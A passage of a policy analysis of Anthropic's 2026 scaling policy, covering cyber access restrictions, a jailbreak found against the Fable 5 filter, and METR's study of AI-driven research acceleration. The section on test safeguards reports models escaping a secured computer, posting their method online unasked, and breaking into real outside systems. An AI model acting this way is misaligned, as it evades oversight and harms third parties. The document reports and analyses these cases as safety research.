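The tiers help determine which protections Anthropic needs before a broad release. California can penalise developers for breaking their own published frameworks, so these tiers have more legal force than anything in the RSP, but they do not explain what Anthropic did in 2026 either.

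### A restriction the policy did not require

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, the day RSP 3.0 took effect. On 7 April it published the model's system card, a report on its abilities and safety, but did not put the model on sale. It offered access only to organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. The programme, Project Glasswing, included Amazon Web Services, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. It had about 50 initial partners, according to Davison (2026) in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*.

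The evidence for caution was strong. With little human guidance, the model found unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and turned many of them into working attacks. It solved every challenge that Anthropic ran from a standard hacking benchmark. In outside tests, it became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than 10 hours. But it failed in a simulated industrial system and found no new way out of a properly configured, fully patched sandbox (an isolated computer for testing). The simulations also lacked many of the defences that real networks have.

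Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the system card that its decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy did not prevent a general release.

People who favour leaving tiers unwritten can fairly cite this case. Anthropic gave up sales of its best model though no rule required it to, and the safeguards suited the danger. People who repair software need much of the same help as people who attack it. To let vetted defenders work freely, Anthropic monitored its partners' use for three kinds of possible misuse but did not block anything. A rigid rule against dangerous cyber requests would have shut those defenders out.

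But a written tier need not have been that rigid. Since October 2024, ASL-3 had let Anthropic rely on access controls and monitoring for sufficiently trusted users, while requiring intensive adversarial testing for general access. Project Glasswing fits the trusted-user arrangement well. If Anthropic had applied ASL-3 to cyber, it could have run much the same programme, but the restriction would have been mandatory. Anthropic had already written most of a tier, including a description of the ability, which Mythos Preview appears to have met, and the idea of phased access, but it had not promised to act on either.

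Anthropic said more about its next step. In the April system card, it said it planned to block prohibited uses, such as developing computer worms, in general-release models with strong cyber abilities. It also planned to block many or most requests for high-risk work with both offensive and defensive uses. Outsiders could compare that plan with what the company released two months later.

### Fable 5 and the filter

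On 9 June, Anthropic released a new model in two forms with the same weights. Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, which doesn't have the cyber restrictions, and the public got Claude Fable 5, which has a two-stage filter. A monitor checks the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block it. On most interfaces, a blocked request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model.

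Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gave no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8, which the public could already use. This standard is clear, and the company could fail to meet it, but the conclusion holds only while the filter works.

Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in the lower tier of its compliance framework and said it had "chosen" to add the extra protections. That placement is debatable, because the lower tier describes attacks that use known techniques, and Mythos Preview, which was slightly weaker overall, had already found and exploited unknown flaws. But the UK AI Security Institute reported that no model it had tested, including Mythos 5, had completed a simulated attack on a network with some basic defences. Nobody actively defended the network in any of the institute's simulations, so they could not show that a model would succeed alone against a well-run network.

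The evidence on the filter was also mixed. It flagged 407 of 410 runs of a test in which the model tried to exploit browser flaws, but the test measured hacking ability, not skill at evading a filter. Anthropic expected the filter to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. The UK institute's testers found a jailbreak that worked on single questions within a few hours. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to take several steps of an attack but could not reliably get it to finish long tasks. Anthropic had not said how much of this would count as the filter failing, and it released the model while the institute was still testing.

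Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

The dispute was about a technique for bypassing the filter. The Decoder traces the technique to a report from Amazon. Anthropic (2026) replied that it had unlocked only routine defensive work, which several other models could also do. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stops harmless coding requests more often than before.

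The suspension was a much stricter constraint than anything in Anthropic's policy, but it gave outsiders no standard either. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge objected that users had no say in what Anthropic's "abundance of caution" meant, and that Anthropic apparently had no say either. A written tier could have specified how serious a bypass must be before a model comes off the market.

Anthropic has since drafted a scale for judging such cases, and acknowledged that no agreed one existed. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four questions:

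1. How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
2. How many different tasks does it work on?
3. How easily can someone turn it into an attack?
4. How easily can an attacker obtain it?

The scores combine into a level from 0 to 4, which reviewers may raise but not lower. If the answer to the first question is "no further", the level is 0 whatever the other answers are.

The scale would help companies and governments discuss a jailbreak in the same terms. But Anthropic measures an attacker's gain against the tools available at the time. In its example, a jailbreak leads a model to Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. That would have been serious before the flaw became known in 2021, but it would score 0 today because every scanner detects it. This makes sense for one old flaw, but if the same method is applied to whole classes of ability, the standard loosens each time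 a rival releases a stronger model. Anthropic avoided that problem for novel biological weapons by fixing its baseline at 2023.

### How access widened

Anthropic also published a detailed list of what Fable 5's filter should block. The filter blocks plainly criminal or very harmful work, such as making ransomware. It also blocks high-risk work that security professionals do every day, such as authorised break-in tests, "until we have better controls to limit access to known good actors". It often allows searches for flaws that other widely available tools can already find, but blocks many of them as a precaution.

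The sentence about good actors is the closest Anthropic came to a rule for widening access. Considering who is asking makes sense, because the same break-in can be a crime or a paid service depending on who authorised it. But the sentence does not specify who counts as a good actor or how reliable the controls must be.

| Date in 2026 | Who gained access | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| April | About 50 Glasswing partners | Vetting, cybersecurity use only, monitoring without blocking |
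| June | More Glasswing partners; the public, through Fable 5 | Filter on Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 as the fallback |
| August | Security teams at other companies | Safeguards and human review |
| October | More security teams | Several tiers of access |

Anthropic announced the August step in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. In *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 for Security Audits*, Mboizi (2026) describes a scanning service for company security teams that requires human review. In the blog post *Anthropic's security story is getting more interesting, and a little more credible*, claudenews (2026) explains that defenders receive limited outputs, such as a suggested repair, instead of using the model freely. claudenews considers this design useful but doubts that the line between limited outputs and free use will stay sharp. In October, iTnews reported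 the new access tiers in *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*.

Each step may well have been safe. A tool that returns only a suggested repair is harder to misuse than a model that takes any instruction. Delay also has drawbacks. By early June, according to Davison, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, while organisations outside the programme had no access to the model.

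But Anthropic does not appear to have said publicly, before any of these steps, what evidence it would need to widen access. It could have required that its partners first fix a certain share of the serious flaws, or that the filter withstand expert attack for a set period. Without such a condition, outsiders can't tell whether access widened because the risk had fallen or because customers wanted the product. With ASL-3, they could at least compare the finished safeguards with a plan from seven months earlier.

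Anthropic knew enough by April that it could have written down conditions for each later step, even if it had to revise them. It had already tested the model at length and decided roughly what the public version would block.

Anthropic noted in April that it can always take measures the RSP does not require. That freedom let it be cautious, but it can also withdraw such measures without the board approval and public record that it needs to weaken a safeguard written into the policy.

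### Safeguards for the tests themselves

Testing a model's hacking ability can itself be dangerous. In RSP 2.2, Anthropic promised specialised cyber tests but did not say how it would contain a model during them, and version 3.4 has no rule on this either.

The Mythos Preview system card reports that testers told an early version of the model to try to escape from a secured computer and contact a researcher. It did both, and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on obscure public websites.

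Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cyber tests. At least one involved Mythos 5. In its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, the company explained that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. It judged that the models had recklessly discounted signs that the systems were real.

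Anthropic also checked its own sandboxes and found several configuration problems that models had exploited, though none had led to a break-in outside the sandbox, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. It then moved its riskiest internal cyber tests into stronger isolation, set unreleased models to look for weaknesses in that isolation, and resumed external testing under new controls. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that by November the latest model version was also less inclined to escape in controlled tests.

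Anthropic could have specified isolation much earlier. In November 2025, METR's example framework already included isolated test environments for models with advanced hacking abilities. A developer can check that a test machine is offline without predicting what the model can do.

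## The automated research threshold that Anthropic met in November 2026

Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold when the company needed one, but it did have a threshold for automated AI research. On 10 November 2026, in a filing for its initial public offering, Anthropic told investors that it had met that threshold. By then the policy listed projects for this stage and a stricter set of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic was still working out what meeting the threshold would change.

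This threshold matters more than the others in the policy. AI that speeds up AI research could make every other danger arrive sooner, and Anthropic's remaining promises to delay development apply only to models past this threshold.

### Two ways to meet the threshold

In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic describes two situations in which it will consider the threshold met:

- **Replacement.** Its models could do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of theirs.
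- **Acceleration.** The pace of AI progress has increased dramatically, probably because of automated research.

Acceleration has several conditions. Anthropic must "observe or expect" that AI capabilities as a whole are improving at double the normal rate. It compares the rate of improvement with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must be a plausible cause of much of the doubling, rather than more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity. Finally, the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

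Doubling the rate is more demanding than it sounds, because progress multiplies. In Anthropic's own example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient:

3 × 3 = 9

A normal year brings a 9-fold improvement, so two normal years bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). A doubled pace fits both years into one, so that year has to bring an 81-fold improvement rather than 18-fold.

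If computing power still only triples, researchers would have to supply the other 27-fold gain through better algorithms. Algorithms normally improve threefold a year, so this would be three years of progress in one (3 × 3 × 3 = 27).

Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling the rate of progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic, tried to estimate the difference. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumed that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast as before. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, as well as time to think of them. If time and computing power matter equally, then

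pace of discovery ∝ √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, doubling the pace takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. The easiest discoveries also run out sooner at a faster pace, so Cotra guessed that sustaining the doubled pace might take about ten times the labour. The model is very simple, and she stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower. But it explains how researchers could feel ten times as productive at a company whose models were improving only twice as fast.

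### How the definition changed as models approached it

In March 2025, Anthropic measured acceleration against the pace of progress in 2018–2024. By April 2026, it was instead comparing progress with what it would expect at the time without AI.

| | April 2026 (version 3.1) | July 2026 (version 3.4) |
|---|---|---|
| How fast progress must be | Double the rate expected without significant help from AI | Double that rate, and also double the fastest rate sustained without such help |
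| What must follow if the trend continues | It "could" lead to even greater acceleration | It "seems likely" to do so |

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), Anthropic described the April revisions as mostly clarifications. It acknowledged that the new definition made some substantive changes, which it said brought the wording closer to what it had meant all along.

The July change addressed the case where progress would slow without AI's help. Suppose a company's models normally gain 10 points a year on some scale of ability. Ideas are getting harder to find, so without AI the models would gain only 5 points this year, but with AI's help they gain 10 again. Under the April wording, the company has doubled its rate of progress, because 10 is twice 5, even though its models are improving no faster than before. Under the July wording, the models would have to gain 20 points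 for the company's progress to count as doubled.

Anthropic explained that it would not consider the threshold crossed if AI sped up progress only as quickly as other factors slowed it, leaving the pace level. The company wanted the threshold to mark "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems make better AI systems at an increasing rate, and it admitted that this had been hard to define.

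That is a good reason, and the added baseline is easier to check. Outsiders with enough data can compare this year's rate of improvement with that of earlier years, but nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would be improving its models without AI.

However, both July changes made the threshold harder to meet. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, one week before the date for which Anthropic would assess its models in its next Risk Report. The case that Anthropic excluded is also dangerous, because a company that gets half of its progress from AI depends heavily on systems that could sabotage its research, even if its overall pace is level. Anthropic could have kept the April definition as an earlier threshold with milder requirements. It noted in both versions that adding such thresholds might be sensible, but it did not add one.

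The change was therefore partly a redefinition, though Anthropic published and explained it. It kept the company below the threshold only briefly, since Anthropic declared four months later that it had met the stricter version.

### From a weak survey to a factor of 1.97

In May 2026, METR found that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research, although METR accepted the claim on other evidence.

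Much of the problem was the small survey of how staff used the models. METR objected to its wording and coarse answer choices, and cited its own earlier research showing that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI would greatly speed up research before being able to fully automate it. It recommended better surveys and other evidence that could give earlier warning.

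By August, Claude was writing a large majority of the code merged into Anthropic's production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In its August Risk Report, Anthropic estimated the resulting acceleration at less than a factor of 2. The company was fairly confident that AI had not caused the speed-up in 2025, but it believed its models had since been a key reason the faster trend continued.

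The private version of the report was less reassuring. In it, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2.

METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. In the policy's example, that would turn a 9-fold annual improvement into about a 76-fold one, compared with 81-fold at the threshold. No one can measure progress precisely enough to distinguish the two. The public statement that the acceleration was "less than 2" was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

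METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which it described as an early warning. These judgements are consistent because a company can reach an early warning well before it is in danger. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July.

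The July revision may not have decided the matter. According to Benzinga, Anthropic did not yet believe that its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, a comparison close to the one it had used in April. But the estimate was so near 2 that small choices about how to measure progress could have changed the answer.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On the same day, METR published the results of a much larger study, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it used the company's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

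The evaluators did not ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models, but they saw those models' test scores and learned when each model had become available to most employees. These data were valuable because the public sees only what a company releases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump in ability with Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. That explanation does not fit once the internal models are included, and the estimated acceleration rises from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

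METR's public estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The evaluators compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025.

| Way of estimating | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other reasonable choices of method | From 1.1 to 2.9 times |
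| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment, including private evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not choices such as which models to include and how to compare easy tests with hard ones, which could change the answer considerably. METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. It got a lower figure when it included other developers' models, and suggested that either the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low or Anthropic tuned its models to the tests less than other companies did.

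The estimate applies to clearly specified tasks that someone can grade. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported more broadly that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year before. METR was uncertain how far the gains on tests carried over to open-ended work. Anthropic's models were nearing the maximum score on many of the tests, which makes further progress harder to measure.

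The evaluators then estimated how much of the acceleration came from AI. They ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as a cause. They thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, but AI was responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80 percent. They called that figure very uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. One researcher said people now tried many ideas they would once have skipped because each would have taken a day or two to program. Another thought hiring was probably the largest factor.

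In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. That is close to Cotra's figure, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

### Whether METR's findings meet the definition

On 6 November, Cotra concluded from METR's study that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She had not seen the redacted evidence. Her conclusion is well supported under one baseline but less certain under the other.

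| Condition | What METR found | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Double the fastest pace sustained without AI | About double the pace of March 2024 to October 2025 | That period may have been unusually slow for Anthropic |
| Double the pace expected today without AI | AI causes perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration | This gives less than a doubling on a simple calculation |
| Automation plausibly causes much of the doubling | Probably most of it by October 2026 | The share is a subjective estimate |
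| Further acceleration seems likely | No bottleneck that would clearly prevent it | Anthropic redacted the details |

Cotra summarised the test as progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. The other baseline is harder to meet. Call the old pace 1 and the new pace 2. If AI causes 80 percent of the increase, other factors cause the remaining 0.2, so without AI the pace would now be 1.2. The effect of AI is then

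2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7

which is less than double. The calculation is crude, because AI and extra staff may each make the other more useful, and the inputs are uncertain. If the new pace were 3 instead of 2, the same method would give about 2.1. METR considered a pace of 3 possible, so its findings are compatible with either verdict.

Most of the evidence that could settle this remains private. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models, but Anthropic did not let it describe them publicly. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. Brinsa reports that McCandlish had reached many of the same conclusions as METR.

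His argument about rivals has some force for this threshold. A detailed account of how a company doubled its pace would also show others how to do the same, which could spread the danger. But Anthropic itself decided both what to redact and whether it had met the threshold, and METR noted that readers had to rely on the company's judgment much more than would be ideal.

METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safe, but Anthropic dropped that part of the project midway. METR disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also recognised that companies could deny it access in future if it objected to redactions.

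### How the prospectus changed

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares while METR finished its study. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement describing its business and the risks to investors. Anthropic filed its first version on 26 October and amended it twice within about two weeks. Zinner compared what each one contained about the threshold:

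| Filing | Whether Anthropic had met the threshold | Whether it would notice faster progress in time |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | It had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold | It might notice a significant acceleration only afterwards |
| 2 November | It "may imminently meet" the threshold | It had already missed one until afterwards |
| 10 November | It had determined that it met the threshold | It kept the admission about the past |

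In the last filing, the company explained that it had reached this conclusion because of how fast it was progressing overall and what it thought later models would be able to do, not because of anything its existing models had shown. It added that it was still assessing the data.

On 9 November, the day before, Anthropic had published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model. Anthropic wrote in the card that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain, and that the model did not seem close to replacing the company's entire research staff.

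The two statements are compatible. Anthropic can test for replacement one model at a time because it depends on what a model can do, but testing a single model cannot establish acceleration, which depends on how fast models improve from one generation to the next. The policy also counts expected acceleration, so a company could believe that its newest model falls short and still expect the next few models to bring a doubling.

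Counting expectations in the threshold makes sense for this danger because, by the time test scores show a faster trend, researchers have already used AI to build the models that produced those scores. Anthropic admitted that it had once noticed an acceleration only afterwards, which shows that the problem was real. A threshold that counts expectations lets a company prepare before the evidence is complete, much as Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 before it had proof that the model needed it.

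Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's expectation, which is a weakness. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when it expected that to happen. METR had seen forecasts for future models, but they were among the redacted material. An unsupported forecast does little harm when it leads a company to be careful, but it would be more worrying if a company used a private forecast to explain why it had not met a threshold.

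Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so investors seem to have been told first. The policy did not require faster disclosure. Anthropic must discuss its thresholds in each Risk Report, but those come only every three to six months. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly. A determination about the future does not clearly trigger that rule, because there is no particular model to analyse.

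Securities law may have put more pressure on Anthropic than the policy did. Investors can sue a company over a misleading registration statement, and with about $81 billion of shares for sale, the potential damages were far larger than California's maximum penalty of $1 million for breaking a safety framework. But securities law protects people from losing money on shares, so it requires a company to disclose a danger, not to reduce it.

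Investors also gained little power over what happened next. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that a company controlled by the co-founders would hold 50.1 percent of the general voting power. The Long-Term Benefit Trust would choose a majority of the board, which approves changes to the scaling policy. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust.

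### What Anthropic had ready

Anthropic had written much more for this threshold than OpenAI had for its Critical tier, but it had divided the material between what it planned to do itself and what it thought every developer should do.

| | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Theft and misuse | Ambitious research projects on security; an internal team that finds more jailbreaks than outside bounty hunters | A strong argument that even groups backed by leading states could not use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe; security at roughly SL4 |
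| People inside the company | Records of all critical AI development work, with AI searching them for threats | Controls that work even against the chief executive and the most privileged engineers |
| Misaligned models | Systematic tests of the models' behaviour and of the methods for auditing it | A strong argument that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves, even if they may have tampered with the evidence |
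| Outside checks | Reports on progress, reviewed by at least one disinterested expert body | Eventually, third parties that decide which arguments are adequate |

The most concrete of Anthropic's plans is to have "eyes on everything". The company would keep central records of all the important steps in building its models and use AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, and training that departs from the published principles for Claude. This plan is well suited to the danger Anthropic warned of in its filing, which was that as Claude did more of the work, people might lose sight of some processes and find them hard to understand or control.

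But the plan has no standard that the records must meet before research can continue. A company could start collecting them, find large gaps and carry on. The plan for security is even less definite. Anthropic promises to research better protection but not to reach any particular level, including SL4, which it recommends to the industry.

Anthropic's March 2025 policy would have required it either to describe the safeguards for a comparable acceleration, probably including the ASL-4 security safeguards it had not yet written, or to stop training. Anthropic removed the requirement to stop training when it rewrote the policy in 2026, nine months before it declared that it had met the threshold.

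Anthropic's remaining promises to delay cover only "highly capable" models and depend on evidence about its competitors. It makes no promise to delay in the more likely situation where a rival with weak or unknown safeguards is close behind.

Anthropic defines a highly capable model as one that crosses the automated research threshold, but the threshold concerns acceleration, which is a rate of progress over several models. In November, Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold but that its newest released model had not, so it is unclear whether any existing model counts as highly capable. The promises also cover a model that the company "will imminently develop", so they could still apply if the expected models are close. However, an outside review is automatically required only when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a highly capable model, so a forecast alone would not trigger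 one. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also require a review.

Anthropic told investors that it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. It would have to determine which of the competitive situations it was in, whether its promises to delay had taken effect, and how much of its plan it needed to finish before going further. The company could have answered most of these questions in advance, since none of them required knowing how the future models would work.

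### A short list from 2025

Other people had tried to specify safeguards for this stage beforehand. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed four for any developer whose AI agents significantly automate or accelerate AI development:

1. The developer should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how it trains and tests its systems, even as it automates that work.
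2. It should have robust tools to detect AI agents that seriously misuse its computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs.
3. It should quickly tell its home government about any potentially catastrophic risks that emerge.
4. It should have enough security to stop insiders and outsiders from stealing its critical software, if rapid improvement to catastrophic abilities becomes possible.

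The list is short, contains no numbers, and leaves room for argument about words such as "robust" and "thoroughly". But it is a counterexample to the claim that nobody could write safeguards for this threshold until models reached it. The second item closely resembles Anthropic's plan to search its records. The third has no equivalent in Anthropic's plan for automated research, although the company promises to share proposals with policymakers at its threshold for novel weapons.

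The larger difference is in the first and fourth items, where Clymer and colleagues describe conditions that a developer should satisfy, while Anthropic describes work that it intends to do. A developer that loses track of how its AI agents train new models fails the first condition, even if it has many monitoring projects under way. Anthropic warned of this loss of visibility in its filing.

Outside researchers can write such conditions more easily than a company can accept them, because the researchers don't have to pay for the security or explain a pause to investors. The list also doesn't show that its four safeguards would be enough. Its title calls them a bare minimum, and a company that implemented all four could still train a model with dangerous goals.

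### What followed

Two days after the determination, Zinner wrote that Anthropic had promised further reports but had not yet explained what it would do differently. Anthropic had also said in the Mythos 5.2 system card that it would soon publish more about the overall acceleration.

In September, before Anthropic met the threshold, Amodei named AI's growing role in building its own successors as his first concern and urged the industry to slow down. But Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's October filing that the company would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. He expected it to take only one step alone, which was to let outside evaluators work inside the company, as METR had just done. He also concluded from the filing that automated research was central to Anthropic's business plan, and that the company was warning it would lose to its rivals if the effort failed. On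 his reading, Anthropic was telling investors that it needed the acceleration its policy treated as a danger.

Amodei proposed speed limits and some voluntary steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had not written any speed limit into its scaling policy. The monitoring, alignment tests, security research and outside review in version 3.4 all predated the determination, and each can proceed while the models keep improving at the faster rate.

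Mowshowitz endorsed a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic for METR's full report and whatever else the company knew about its own acceleration. Lawmakers could then examine this private evidence without publishing information that rivals could use, but they would still need experts to interpret it.

The faster pace also makes the timing of Anthropic's reports a problem. The company published its last Risk Report in mid-August, so its policy requires the next by mid-February 2027. In the policy's example, six months of normal progress bring a 3-fold improvement, and six months at double the pace bring a 9-fold one. Anthropic could publish on schedule and still let a year's worth of normal progress pass between reports. Its 2023 policy avoided this by requiring new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, however quickly that increase came.
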